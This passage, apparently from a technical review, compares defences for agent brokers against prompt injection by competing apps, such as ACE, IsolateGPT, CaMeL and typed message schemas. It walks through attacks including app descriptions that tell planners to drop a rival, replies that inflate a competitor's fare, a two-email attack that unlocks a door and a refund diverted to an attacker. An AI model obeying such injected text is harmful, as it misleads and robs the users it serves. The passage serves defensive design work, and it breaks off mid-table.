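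The platform passed the hostile text to the agent every time. In 1,440 trials across eight models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini Flash and Mistral followed it in 99–100% of cases, GPT-4o in 68% and Llama 3.3 70B in 10%. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Pro never did. Several of these models were well behind the leading ones by the time the paper appeared in July 2026, and newer models may resist better. However, Louck tested only three variants of the attack, so another wording might work even on the models that never followed the text. If a broker's routing depends on the planner ignoring hostile descriptions, its operator would have to repeat such tests after every change of model.

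### Planning before reading any description

Li and colleagues propose Abstract-Concrete-Execute (ACE), a design that avoids this dependence by making the plan before any model reads what the apps' developers wrote.

The abstract planner receives the user's query but no information about the installed apps. A model first generates hypothetical apps that the task would need. Each of these abstract apps has a name, a short description and a type signature (the data types of its inputs and output), but no working code. For the ride request, the model might generate a FareEstimator that takes two strings, the origin and the destination, and returns a number.

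The abstract planner then writes the plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python, calling the abstract apps as if they were functions. In the paper's example, the program loads file.txt, passes the text to a summariser and displays the result. Plans can branch and loop within limits. For example, a for-loop can only count through a range of integers. These limits make it easier for ordinary software to analyse every possible path before anything runs.

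The plan can also request every installed app that implements an abstract app. To find the cheaper ride, it could collect a fare from each of those apps and compare the fares in plain code, without using a model.

Next, the concrete planner looks for installed apps that can replace the abstract ones. It first compares their descriptions numerically and discards installed apps whose descriptions are too far in meaning from the abstract app's. A second model then compares one abstract app with one installed app at a time and returns success or failure. If the two match but their inputs or outputs differ in form, the model also writes small functions to convert between them.

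This separation defeats the attack on MetroHail because the model judges MetroHail in a call that contains none of QuickRide's text. An instruction in QuickRide's description to exclude MetroHail cannot affect that judgment. The yes-or-no answer also gives developers less reason to boast, because "the most reliable fare calculator" cannot match any better than "a fare calculator".

Even a perfect match cannot add steps to the plan, because the program already exists when the match is made. Apps' replies cannot add steps either, because ACE keeps them out of the models' context.

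### Preferring the plan with fewer privileges

Several installed apps may match each abstract app, so several concrete plans may be possible. ACE rejects plans that would send data where the user's labels forbid it, then compares the rest by the privileges they need, such as access to the network, files or the wider system.

ACE ranks plan P above plan Q only if Q's apps together require every privilege that P's apps require, plus at least one more.

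Suppose the task is to load a document and summarise it, and two pairs of apps could do it. In plan X, the loader needs network and file access and the summariser needs file and system access, so R(X) = {network, files, system}. In plan Y, the loader needs only file access and the summariser only network access, so R(Y) = {network, files}. ACE chooses Y because R(Y) is a proper subset of R(X). If Y's summariser also needed system access, the two sets would be equal and ACE would choose at random. It would also choose at random between plans that need {network, files} and {files, system}, since neither set contains the other.

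The rule is cautious because it doesn't require judging whether network access is worse than system access. But taking the union discards information about which app holds which privilege. The union is {network, files} both for a single app that can read files and use the network and for two apps with one privilege each. The single app could send a document to its developer on its own, while the two apps could do so only if the plan passed the document from one to the other.

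The rule also can't decide between the ride apps if both need only network access. When the plan needs a single fare, ACE would choose between them at random, as Android did between background services. A developer could exploit this by publishing the same app under several names. If three of four matching apps came from QuickRide's developer, that developer would receive the request three times out of four. Collecting fares from every matching app would at least include MetroHail in the comparison.

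### What a false description can still do

ACE prevents an app's description from affecting other apps, but the description still influences whether its own app is matched to a request. An app that claims to estimate fares but does something else has a good chance of matching, because the model's decision is based on the description rather than the code.

Li and colleagues make this easier by instructing the matching model to match the two apps if at all possible, and to refuse only when the descriptions have completely different purposes. The model may treat a parameter called "id" as equivalent to one called "name". A hostile description could also contain instructions for the matching model itself. These could not remove a competitor, but they might turn a failed match into a successful one or affect the conversion functions that the model writes. An implementer should therefore run those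 functions with no more privileges than the app itself has.

A stricter matcher would reject useful apps more often, and ACE already rejects some. In one test, a user asked to "find my future flight". The abstract planner invented an app that searches for flights by origin, destination and date. The installed app searched existing reservations, which was what the user needed, but the matching model rejected it as having a different purpose, so the task failed. A planner that could see the installed apps would probably have interpreted the request correctly. Li and colleagues suggest that users can avoid some of these failures by giving more detail in the query.

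When a test query mentioned Dropbox, the abstract planner put "Dropbox" in the name of its abstract app, and the concrete planner matched it to an installed Dropbox app. Naming a company in a query gives users some control over who receives their data, but the matching model uses only an app's name and description, and an impostor can write "Dropbox" in both.

### Signed descriptions

A digital signature can expose that impostor. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) proposes a set of protocols in which agents prove their identity and abilities to one another. Each skill (code that an agent runs) and each tool (an outside service that it calls) comes with a signed manifest. The manifest lists its issuer, the agent that holds it, the permissions required, and what the skill or tool provides. A skill's manifest also includes a digest of the skill's code, which is a short value that changes if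 the code does. A tool's manifest also includes the tool's address and a digest of its interface.

Before dealing with an agent, another party checks four things about each manifest:

- The signature belongs to the stated issuer, and any endorsement from the central registry is valid.
- The manifest was issued to the agent presenting it, so that nobody can reuse a copy.
- The permissions it requires fall within the maximum set that the registry has certified for that agent.
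- It has not expired and nobody has revoked it.

A broker could apply similar checks to the apps it chooses between. An impostor could not sign as Dropbox without Dropbox's key, but the broker would have to compare the publisher's full identity to avoid repeating the mistake that let eviljumptime.com through. The broker could also group matching apps by publisher before choosing at random. Publishing one app three times would then give a developer no advantage, as long as the registry stopped developers from enrolling under several identities.

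The four checks don't support Zou and colleagues' further claim that an agent cannot advertise capabilities it does not possess. A manifest can pass all four even if QuickRide's developer, under its real name, describes a dishonest fare calculator as an honest one. The signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that it is true. A signed description can also contain an instruction to exclude MetroHail.

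Louck makes the same distinction in a defence for commerce platforms. The defence verifies the integrity of what a service returns, but does not try to prevent manipulation through the wording of a description, because no protocol-level check can remove it.

InterSAGE also lets agents label themselves with tags such as "legal-review", which others use to search for candidates. The tags grant no permissions, but they affect which agents appear in the results, and Zou and colleagues acknowledge that the tags may become misleading if no one governs them. They present the design without a performance evaluation or adversarial tests. The design also depends on a registry, and they say it would be catastrophic if that registry were compromised.

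Signatures are still useful because they identify an app's publisher. If an app turns out to be dishonest, the broker can stop accepting that publisher's manifests and treat its other apps as suspect. Signatures complement ACE's separate matching, which limits the harm a description can do but does not identify who wrote it. Neither method replaces testing what the app does.

### Hiding the user's installed apps

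Routing can also reveal which apps a user has. IsolateGPT hides this from its spokes so that they cannot recognise the user by their combination of apps. The presence of a single app can also be sensitive, such as a fertility tracker or a debt-advice app.

ACE's abstract planner works without information about which apps the user has installed. Li and colleagues justify this as protection against manipulation, but it also keeps the plan from revealing anything about the user's apps beyond what the query did. This privacy benefit ends at the matching step, which gives a model the descriptions of installed apps. If that model runs on another company's servers, the company can see those descriptions too.

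In InterSAGE, by contrast, an agent publishes a record of its skills and tools so that others can find and verify it, and shows its full identity attributes to any agent it deals with. Zou and colleagues leave selective disclosure to future work. It would let an agent prove that it has a required capability without revealing the rest. Public records suit a business offering a service to strangers but are a poor fit for a personal agent, because its list of tools is largely a list of its owner's accounts.

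For a personal agent, the broker should use the signed identities to check both sides but keep them private, and give each app only a temporary identifier, as IsolateGPT does. This hides an app's identity only if apps that perform the same function share a message format. If each drive app had its own format, the format would identify the app.

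## Defining the messages when requests are in natural language

In IsolateGPT, the drive app's developer defines the format of a valid request by declaring each function's name and the data types of its request and reply. Wu and colleagues expect the operators to check some types automatically, such as dates and integers, but leave raw strings for the user to check. Nearly everything a user asks of an agent starts as a sentence, so the broker can check only the parts of a request that the format expresses as a type other than a raw string.

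### Form, meaning and authority

A message definition can specify a message's fields and their data types (form), what each field stands for (meaning), and what the receiver may do on receiving it (authority).

*A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) uses a weather example to separate the form of a message from its meaning. Two agents that exchange a temperature must agree on the name of the field and on what its number means, such as the temperature in central London in degrees Celsius. A program can check that the field contains a number, but it cannot tell from the number 40 whether the sender was using Celsius or Fahrenheit. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of agent protocols, also treats syntax and semantics as separate layers.

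A request can have the correct form and a clear meaning but still lack authority. Suppose the drive app receives a request with the operation "delete" and the name of an existing file. Whether the app should delete the file depends on who is asking and what the user has allowed. In Hardy's story, BILL was a valid file name and clearly referred to one file, but the customer had no right to write to it.

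A schema is a machine-readable list of a message's fields and types, so it specifies only the message's form. Field names may suggest the meaning to a reader, but the program that validates the message does not interpret them. Authority cannot come from anything the sender writes, because an app can fill in a field to say that the user approved a deletion even if the user did not. The broker should attach the authority from its own record of what the user has permitted, and reject any message in which an app tries to set it.

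### What each data type lets through

The table lists common types in order of how hard it is to hide an instruction in them.

| Type | Example field | What a check can exclude | What a sender can still convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | `ride_available` | Anything except true and false | A false answer |
| Fixed list | `file_type` | Any value that is not on the list | A wrong choice from the list |
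| Number | `fare` | Words, and figures outside a range | A false figure, or encoded text if the range is very wide |
| Date | `departure` | Words, impossible dates, dates outside a range | A false date |
| URL | `receipt_link` | Malformed addresses and unapproved domains | Words in the rest of the address, and whatever the linked page contains |
| Free text | `note` | Excessive length and some characters | Anything, including an instruction |

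A field with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits per message. A boolean carries at most one bit, a choice from a list of 50 values about 5.6, and a date within a ten-year range about 12. A note of 200 printable characters can carry about 1,300 bits, which is more than enough for an instruction. These amounts add up across fields and messages.

Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, accept only the first three types in the table. They reason that a number cannot contain an instruction, because an instruction needs free text. This is true of a rating from 0 to 10, but an integer with no upper limit can encode text of any length, and so can a long list of small integers, one per character. The receiving model would have to decode the numbers before it could follow an instruction hidden in them, which it is unlikely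 to do unless something else prompts it. Jacob and colleagues cap the length of lists to prevent this, and a broker should also cap the size of each number.

Dates are nearly as safe if a program parses them strictly. In *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025) check each date in a range separately and rebuild the range only if both are valid, which leaves no room for extra words. A date that passes this check may still be the wrong one.

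A broker should treat a URL as free text unless the whole address is on an approved list or the user supplied it. Wu and colleagues include URLs among the types an operator may be able to check without the user. A program can check an address's syntax and compare its domain with a list, but the rest of the address is close to free text, since a model can read words joined by hyphens. Opening the address also brings in a page that nobody has checked, and the request for that page can carry data out.

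A message can also carry text that the receiving model never reads. Jacob and colleagues do this with opaque variables, named containers whose contents the user can read but the model that chooses actions cannot. In their calendar agent, an opaque variable holds the description of a meeting, and the agent copies it into the user's calendar without reading it. But the agent can also read the calendar, so an instruction hidden in the description could reach the agent's context during a later task unless something still marks the description as untrusted.

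The table ranks types by their risk of carrying hidden instructions, not by the damage a wrong value can do. For example, a boolean called `payment_approved` has the safest type, but a wrong value in it could do more damage than any note.

### One request in three formats

The request to the drive app for annual_report.pdf shows what each step towards typed fields costs. In the loosest version, both sides exchange text:

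```
request   text
reply     text, with an optional file
```

A partly typed version separates out whatever is easy to list:

```
request   operation       one of: find, fetch
          file_name       text, up to 100 characters
          file_type       one of: pdf, document, spreadsheet, image, any
          changed_after   date, optional
          note            text, up to 300 characters, optional
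reply     status          one of: found, not_found, several_matches
          file            attachment, optional
          message         text, up to 300 characters, optional
```

A fully typed version has no text for a model to read:

```
request   operation       one of: fetch
          file            identifier issued by the broker for this task
reply     status          one of: delivered, not_found, refused
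          file            attachment that no model opens
          size_kb         whole number from 0 to 25,000
```

The fully typed request cannot contain the text "annual_report.pdf". Since the user's sentence contains the name, the broker can look for a file with exactly that name and issue an identifier for it, such as file_17. Jacob and colleagues use a similar method in an agent that fixes software bugs. The model that reads the bug report cannot pass on a file's path, so it gives the file's position in a numbered list, and a program turns the number back into the path.

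The all-text version can express any task, but it cannot safely run tasks unattended. For example, if a user wants the newest timesheet sent to a manager every Friday, someone has to check each message for hidden instructions or accept the risk of not checking.

The partly typed version does not support operations that its designer left off the list, such as merging three files or removing a column of salaries before sending a spreadsheet. It can still find "the budget Maria and I worked on before the trip", because that description fits in the note. However, the note can also hold an instruction to the drive app's model. Deleting the note would not fully solve this, because a 100-character file name can still hold a short instruction.

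The fully typed version cannot handle the search for Maria's budget or "attach the latest report", although a designer who foresaw the second request could add an option to sort by date. Because no model opens the attachment, the agent also cannot summarise the report in the body of the email.

The identifier in the fully typed version works like Saltzer and Schroeder's ticket, because it gives access only to the file the user named. This protection comes from the broker's rule about identifiers, not from the data type. If the field were an integer index into a list of all the user's files, the format would still be fully typed, but a redirected model could select a different file by writing 18 instead of 17.

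### Restricting the data types

Jacob and colleagues measured how much such restrictions reduce performance on three tasks. In each task, one model reads the untrusted text and passes only typed fields to a second model, which chooses the actions.

For a shopping agent, the format reduces each product review to two whole numbers from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. The agent receives the median of each and the number of reviews. On 500 shopping requests with GPT-4o, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 31.7% to zero, while the share of successful purchases hardly changed, from 21.8% to 22.4%. The median also limits the effect of false data, because a single hostile review among many can barely move it.

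The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. Its format reduces the other person's messages to a list of time slots from a fixed set. The defence reduced leaks of the user's calendar details from 63% of conversations to none, and the agent arranged 91% of meetings successfully, compared with 90% without it.

The bug-fixing agent lost much more performance. Its format allowed only a bug category from a list of about fifty, an estimate of how extensive the fix would be, and a list of suspicious places in the code, each with a file number, line numbers and a role. On 180 real bug reports with GPT-5.2, the attack success rate fell from 98.9% to zero, but the share of bugs fixed also fell, from 68.3% to 45.0%. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to the importance of natural-language context in these reports. For example, the format had no way to describe what the program should have done.

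The three zeros follow more from the design than from the tests. The typed fields cannot express the request made in any of the attacks, and Jacob and colleagues exclude false information from their definition of prompt injection. A hostile bug report could still point the agent to the wrong file. Jacob and colleagues also found that a good format takes work to design. The one for bug reports needed considerable testing on a separate set of bugs.

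In the bug-fixing agent, a planning model sees the typed fields and a clean copy of the code. It writes three possible repair plans in ordinary prose, and the acting model reads the best one. Jacob and colleagues consider this safe because the planning model never saw the bug report. Free text is dangerous when someone untrusted could have influenced it, so a broker that records where each piece of text came from can allow some of it.

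### Converting prose into a closed protocol

Jacob and colleagues control both ends of the exchange. A hotel's or insurer's agent, however, will write prose even if the user's agent would prefer another format. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore put a converter, which they call a firewall, between the two agents.

For each kind of task, they define a language 𝓛 = (𝒦, 𝒱, 𝒯). 𝒦 is a finite set of permitted keys, such as `price_per_night`. 𝒱 gives each key either a list of valid values or a type, and 𝒯 contains the constraints on typed values. No key exists for a general message or request. An incoming message goes through three steps:

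1. A language model reads the prose and fills in the keys, so that "about 145 euros a night" becomes the number 145 under `price_per_night`.
2. An ordinary program removes every key that is not in 𝒦 and every value that fails its check.
3. Where a value has to be text, such as the name of a hotel, the program replaces it with an identifier like hotel_3 and keeps the real name in a table. When the user's agent replies about hotel_3, the program restores the name before the reply goes out.

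In one test, an outside agent promoted a property $35,000 over the user's budget, citing urgency and future returns. The user's agent received only fields such as the property's type, price and number of bedrooms. It found the price too high and asked for alternatives.

Abdelnabi and colleagues used a model to build the languages. It read sample conversations from each domain and listed the information that the parties exchanged, which produced between 112 and 217 keys for travel, property and insurance. They used only harmless conversations, since hostile ones would have added keys that no honest party needs, such as a full medical history.

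In travel planning with GPT-5, the converter alone cut the success rate of attempts to manipulate the agent from 55.32% to 1.09%. For attempts to extract personal data, the rate fell from 88.51% to 20.67%. The agent still covered 94.49% of the user's goals, compared with 95.44% without the converter. A closed set of keys limits what the other side can ask for as well as what it can say. When an outside agent requested prescription details on the pretext of a medical check, the request did not get through because the travel language had no key for it.

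About three-quarters of the attempts that still manipulated the agent were offers that fitted the format, such as insurance add-ons the user did not need. The verifier cannot distinguish these from useful offers. It also accepts invented prices and ratings. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing the sales talk may leave the agent with fewer reasons to be suspicious. They suggest comparing figures with a trusted source, or flagging implausible ones, such as €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris.

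The claim that the verifier catches any error or manipulation in the first step is too strong. If a hostile message causes the converting model to record a price of 95 when it was 145, the verifier will accept 95 as a valid price. The design keeps instructions away from the user's agent, but the accuracy of the values still depends on a model that reads hostile text.

### Letting the agents negotiate

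Both of these designs need a format before the exchange starts. Agora, a protocol by Marro and colleagues, lets the agents write one themselves. Two agents begin in natural language. If they keep repeating the same kind of exchange, they negotiate a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages they will use from then on. Each agent can then have its model write a short program to handle those messages, so later exchanges don't need the model.

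In a demonstration of Agora, a booking agent for a London tour company asks a weather agent for forecasts. They agree that each request will contain a location and a date, and each reply a temperature, precipitation amount and weather condition. Negotiating the format and writing the programs cost $0.043, compared with $0.020 for an average exchange in natural language, so the format paid for itself on the third use. In a network of 100 agents, handling 1,000 requests cost $7.67 with Agora and $36.23 with natural language.

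Marro and colleagues designed Agora to be cheap and flexible, but they did not test it against attacks. It has several weaknesses when used between apps that do not trust each other.

The weather document gives the condition the type "string" and then lists the four permitted values, from "sunny" to "snowy", in a sentence. The receiver's own model writes the code that checks the message. If that code checked only the declared type, it would accept a paragraph of instructions as a weather condition, but it would reject the paragraph if it enforced the whole document.

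The document is also free text from another party. A receiver without it downloads it from an address the sender supplies and checks it against a hash. A matching hash shows that it is the document the sender meant, but not that it is harmless. The receiver's model then reads the document and may write code from it, which gives a hostile author more influence than a single message would.

Agora also returns to natural language when a program fails unexpectedly. A hostile app could cause such failures to force a return to free text. When a typed exchange fails, a broker should instead stop or ask the user.

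A broker could avoid the first two problems by keeping a library of reviewed documents and generating the checks itself. This would rely on a central authority, which Marro and colleagues wanted to avoid, but a brokered system already has one.

### Two kinds of envelope

*LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) proposes a typed message envelope for negotiations between people's personal agents. The envelope is the standard part of a message that surrounds its content. It records the message's identifier, time, sender and recipients, the sender's capabilities, and a scope that includes the user's consent and an expiry time. The content must match a schema for its kind of message, such as a call for proposals, an offer or an acceptance. A gateway authenticates the sender and validates the message before delivery.

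Of the five proposals, LLM-X comes closest to including authority in the message definition, because it has fields for consent and scope. These fields are useful only if the gateway fills them in or checks them against a record of the user's decision, because a redirected agent can write "opt-in" in the consent field without the user's consent.

The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which Ecma International adopted as a standard in December 2025, lets agents send requests in ordinary prose. Each message has three required fields: format, subformat and content. For an ordinary request, these contain "text", "English" and the request itself. Xing, Topaloglu and colleagues, who describe the design in *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026), expect this to be the main use. Each side's own model then translates the prose into whatever structure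 that side uses internally.

A message can also contain labelled parts, such as one location marked as the pick-up point and another as the drop-off. The standard treats labels as hints and leaves their use to each party's conventions. If MetroHail's convention differed from the broker's, MetroHail could respond to a valid message with a fare for the wrong direction.

Xing and colleagues call this kind of problem semantic drift, where context gets lost or a message is misinterpreted as it passes between systems. They recommend structured parts, labels, references to shared vocabularies and local validation rules where appropriate. Each restores some of the shared structure that NLIP was meant to make unnecessary.

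They also argue that a common envelope provides a single place to enforce security, whatever framework each agent uses. A broker needs such a place, and NLIP would make one easier to build. But when the content is prose, the envelope gives the program enforcing security very little to check.

### Does schema validation stop prompt injection?

Lorenzoni and colleagues write that schema validation mitigates prompt injection, but their experiments cannot show this because the agents were scripted Python programs with no language model. The tests measured speed and message volume. In the longest run, 12 agents made 9,672 offers over 12 hours, with an average delay of about 6 milliseconds. This is good evidence that the exchange is stable when nobody is attacking it.

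The claim also depends on what the schema allows. An offer in LLM-X contains a value, a timestamp and conditions. If the conditions field accepts any string, an offer with an instruction in that field is valid, and the gateway will deliver it. The same applies to model providers' structured-output features, which force a model's answer into a given schema. They guarantee a string where the schema requires one, but don't restrict its content.

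The results of Jacob and colleagues and of Abdelnabi and colleagues support the narrower claim that validation keeps instructions out of the receiving model when every field the model reads has a small set of possible values, and when strings are either hidden from it or reach it only as identifiers. Both designs protect the model by excluding text, and a program enforces that exclusion through validation.

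When apps do not trust each other, the broker or the receiver has to validate each message on arrival, as IsolateGPT's operators do. Wu and colleagues mention tools that constrain a model's output during generation. These help an honest app send valid messages, but a hostile app can switch them off.

### When nobody is attacking

Valid fields can also contain the wrong information when everyone is honest. Wu and colleagues' travel app, for example, received the user's medical history. Both the travel app and the medical-appointment app needed personal data, but the travel app needed a traveller's details and the medical-appointment app needed symptoms.

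The unprotected agent called the travel app's booking function with the user's name, email address and route, and put the health conditions in a field named `other_info`. It also requested first class, although the user had stated no flight preference. It most likely took this from the user's earlier request for the most advanced service available, which was about the doctor's appointment.

A format check would have passed this message, because the health conditions were a string in a field for strings and first class is a real class of service. Both errors were in what the values meant, and even a fixed list of service classes would have allowed first class.

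IsolateGPT's permission request treated the personal data as a single item, so the user's refusal withheld the name and email address along with the medical history. The user then had to supply the missing details by hand. Wu and colleagues accept this extra effort as necessary for security, and conclude that apps should declare precisely what they need.

A format with separate fields for name, date of birth and passport number, and no field for other information, would have reduced the harm because it would have had no place for the medical history. The user could also have allowed the name and refused the rest. The broker can also give health data its own type, so that a value recorded as a diagnosis cannot fill a field meant for travel preferences, even if both are strings.

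This approach has limits, because some travellers need to tell an airline about their health. A fixed list of assistance needs, with options such as a wheelchair, would let many of them ask for help without revealing a diagnosis. Someone whose need is not on the list would still have to explain it in words.

### The case for keeping free text

The main argument for free text is that nobody can list in advance everything people will want to say, as the traveller's case shows. Marro and colleagues describe a trade-off between versatility (handling many kinds of message), efficiency (using few resources per message) and portability (requiring little work from each developer). Their example of a fixed format is open banking, which developers can readily implement but which covers only a narrow range of data. Natural language handles almost anything and needs little programming, but it takes more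 resources to process and is ambiguous.

Xing and colleagues add that fixed formats are brittle, because even a small change to one side's data can break the exchange unless someone manages the versions carefully. They say that an IBM team preparing a demonstration of agents that repair telecoms equipment found it needed a console to show what the agents were doing. The agents that used NLIP could report to the console without any new protocol, but an existing component needed a special interface.

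Abdelnabi and colleagues, whose method removes the most free text, acknowledge that it suits some domains better than others. A designer can list most of the vocabulary used in travel, property and insurance. In writing code or solving open-ended problems, many more fields would have to be strings, and replacing them with identifiers could leave the agent with too little information to work on. The drop in the bug-fixing agent's success rate gives some idea of how much this can hurt performance.

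Free text is still not justified for a fare, a date or the choice of a file. Restricting the format had almost no drawback in the shopping and calendar tests, and brokers will handle many requests of that kind. Free text is worth the risk when the user wants to send the words themselves, as in the body of an email, or when the task is too unusual for anyone to have written a format.

A broker can identify common tasks as Agora does, by counting repeated exchanges. In Agora's 100-agent demonstration, an agent looked for an existing format after three exchanges of the same kind with the same server, and negotiated a new one after five. A broker could carry a rare request as text that the user reads, and flag it for a typed format once it recurs. Someone independent of the two apps should write that format, because either developer might benefit from leaving in a text field that the task doesn't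 need.

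## Keeping an app's reply from steering the agent

A broker can apply the same message formats to requests and replies, but replies are harder to secure. When the email app requests annual_report.pdf, the broker can compare the request with the user's instruction, which was given before any app ran. It has nothing similar to check a reply against, because the agent called the app to get information it did not have. The agent also usually has to read the reply to decide what to do next, so whoever wrote the reply can influence that decision.

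### Two ways to cheat on a fare

Suppose the user wants the cheaper ride from Main Street to Elm Avenue. MetroHail charges $14 and QuickRide charges $16, but QuickRide's developer wants the booking.

QuickRide can reply with a fare of $12 and charge $16 afterwards. The reply is a valid number from the right app, and only QuickRide's developer knows it is false. A broker could compare quotes with later receipts and drop an app that keeps overcharging, but it cannot detect a false quote when it arrives.

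QuickRide can also reply with text that leads the agent's model to add $10 to MetroHail's fare. A broker can prevent this because it already has the true figure from MetroHail's reply, and only has to ensure that nothing from QuickRide can change it before it reaches the user. A realistic aim is therefore to prevent each app from altering another app's answer or choosing the agent's next step, even though it can still misstate its own fare.

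### Replies that reached the hub

Li and colleagues tried two hostile replies on IsolateGPT. In the first test, the system called QuickRide before MetroHail. QuickRide's reply claimed that all fare apps were unsafe and involved in illegal activity. IsolateGPT stopped without calling MetroHail and told the user that a technical problem had occurred, so the user got no fare.

In the second test, MetroHail ran first and returned its true fare. QuickRide's output then contained an instruction for the model in QuickRide's spoke to repeat a passage word for word. The model did so, and the passage left the spoke as an ordinary reply. A model in the hub read it and reported a normal fare for QuickRide and an inflated one for MetroHail.

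Both attacks showed that hostile text can escape the compartment of the app that produced it. The compartments worked as designed, but an app's reply has to leave its compartment to be useful, and it can carry hostile text with it. Li and colleagues demonstrated each attack but did not measure how often it succeeds.

In *Taxonomy, Evaluation and Exploitation of IPI-Centric LLM Agent Defense Frameworks*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an attack that uses two emails. When the user read the first, its content passed from the email app's spoke into the hub's context. The hub's next plan included a smart-lock app that the user had not asked for. The second email contained an instruction to unlock the door. Because the plan already included the lock, the hub's check found nothing unexpected.

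Wu and colleagues called the hub's warnings reasonably reliable on the assumption that the hub's planner works only from vetted information. That assumption failed here. Their design still requires the user's consent for the exchange, but the consent prompt would appear without a warning. Ji and colleagues present this as a single case study, and their large benchmark runs had not exposed the weakness.

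### Which component reads the replies

The two published accounts of IsolateGPT differ on whether a language model in the hub reads the apps' replies. In Wu and colleagues' account, the hub's operator has no model, and a vanilla spoke combines the fares. Li and colleagues describe an "execution manager" in the hub that has a language model. By their account, the hub discards the planner's detailed steps and keeps only the list of apps. The execution manager's model then reads each reply, together with the query and the earlier results, and picks the next app.

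Their test results are easier to reconcile. In Wu and colleagues' test, QuickRide's instruction never left its spoke, so it could not affect MetroHail's fare. Li and colleagues got the spoke's model to copy the instruction into its reply. Wu and colleagues' result therefore does not show that a vanilla spoke would withstand Li and colleagues' attack. A hostile reply might make that spoke's model misreport MetroHail's fare or stop before asking for it.

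How much damage a misled model can do depends on where it runs. In a vanilla spoke, it can spoil the comparison, but it has to go through the hub for anything else. In the hub, it chooses which app runs next and what data that app receives. Anyone building on IsolateGPT should therefore trace every path in the code by which app text can reach a model, and check what that model can do.

The two-email attack is possible whichever description is right, because even an operator without a model can deliver stored app text to the planner.

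### Fixing the plan first

One remedy, called plan-then-execute, is to finish the plan before any app runs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes the principle as planning in a trusted state and then keeping the plan unchanged during execution. This provides control-flow integrity, which in conventional software security means that a program can follow only paths set in advance.

The planner writes the agent's plan from the user's query alone. Whatever the apps return, the agent's calls must form a path through that plan, so app output cannot add a step to it.

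An app's reply can still affect which path the agent takes. If P(q) books the cheaper ride, a false fare from QuickRide can select the branch that books QuickRide. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) calls this control-flow steering. In ACE's planning language, a value from an app can also set how many times a loop runs, so a hostile app might make the agent repeat a planned call many times. A broker should cap the number of repetitions.

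Under a fixed plan, the first attack on the fare query fails because the program calls MetroHail after QuickRide no matter what QuickRide returns. The second attack can still work if a model reads both replies together to compare them.

A fixed order of steps does not protect the details of each step either. In one of Ji and colleagues' tests, the user asked IsolateGPT to refund $10 to a friend. The hub planned to read the recent transactions and then send the money. Hostile text in the transaction data led the model in the spoke to send $100 to the attacker instead. The payment went through because the plan included a payment, though not of that amount or to that recipient. The plan must also fix the arguments of each call, or at least where each argument may come from.

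### Passing replies as values

ACE adds a second remedy. It treats every reply as a value of a declared type and never puts it in a model's context. For the fare query, the finished plan could look like this:

```
metro = MetroHail("Main Street", "Elm Avenue")    # must return a number
quick = QuickRide("Main Street", "Elm Avenue")    # must return a number
if metro <= quick:
    display("MetroHail", metro)
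else:
    display("QuickRide", quick)
```

ACE's broker, the orchestrator, checks the type of each reply and passes the value to the process that runs the plan. Li and colleagues repeated both attacks on the hub against ACE, and neither worked.

QuickRide could still try to keep the user from getting an answer by returning nothing. The orchestrator stops an app that exceeds its time limit and reports the failure to the process running the plan. The plan above doesn't handle that failure, but a good planner would include an instruction to show only MetroHail's fare.

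Some replies have to be text, such as the document summary in ACE's example plan. If the summariser app contains a model, hostile text in the document could distort the summary. The plan only displays the summary, so it cannot start another app, but the user will read it and may believe it.

### A model with no tools

The third remedy suits apps that reply in prose. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, runs the tools and carries data between the models.

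Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the email, and the controller stores it as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller puts the real text into a request to the quarantined model and stores the answer as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model asks the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

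The privileged model sees only the names of the variables. Willison allowed one exception, for answers that a program can verify, such as a choice from a fixed set of categories. He called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use, and one mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection.

Researchers at Google DeepMind also pointed out a gap in the pattern in 2025, when they published a design called CaMeL. Suppose the user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The privileged model plans the right steps, and the quarantined model extracts the address from the notes. If an attacker has tampered with the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address. The agent then follows the plan exactly but sends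 the document to the attacker.

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes CaMeL, which keeps the two models and replaces the controller with a stricter program. The privileged model writes the whole plan as code in a restricted form of Python. A custom interpreter runs the code and records which variables came from which others. It also gives each value tags, called capabilities, that list its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies a policy to those tags.

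In the example with Bob, the address came from the notes, so the interpreter tags it as untrusted. The policy for sending email requires a trusted recipient. If the user's policies don't already accept the address, CaMeL can ask the user before sending. Willison also points out a privacy benefit. The quarantined model has the simpler job, so a small model running on the user's own machine might be enough. The company that hosts the privileged model would then see the user's query but none of the apps' replies.

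If the ride apps answer in prose, the fare query under CaMeL needs two extra lines before the comparison:

```
metro_text = MetroHail("Main Street", "Elm Avenue")
quick_text = QuickRide("Main Street", "Elm Avenue")
metro = quarantined_model("Extract the fare", metro_text, number)
quick = quarantined_model("Extract the fare", quick_text, number)
```

The two calls must be separate because a single call that read both texts and returned both fares would let QuickRide's text change the fare returned for MetroHail, and the interpreter would accept the result. The dual-model pattern protects the planner from the apps, but it protects the apps from each other only if the plan has their texts read in separate calls. A broker for competing apps should enforce this separation itself, because a planner might well combine the calls to save time.

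The table shows what QuickRide can achieve against each version of the fare query.

| How the agent handles replies | Text meant to stop the task | Text meant to raise MetroHail's fare | False QuickRide fare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads each reply, then picks the next step | May prevent the call to MetroHail | May succeed | Succeeds |
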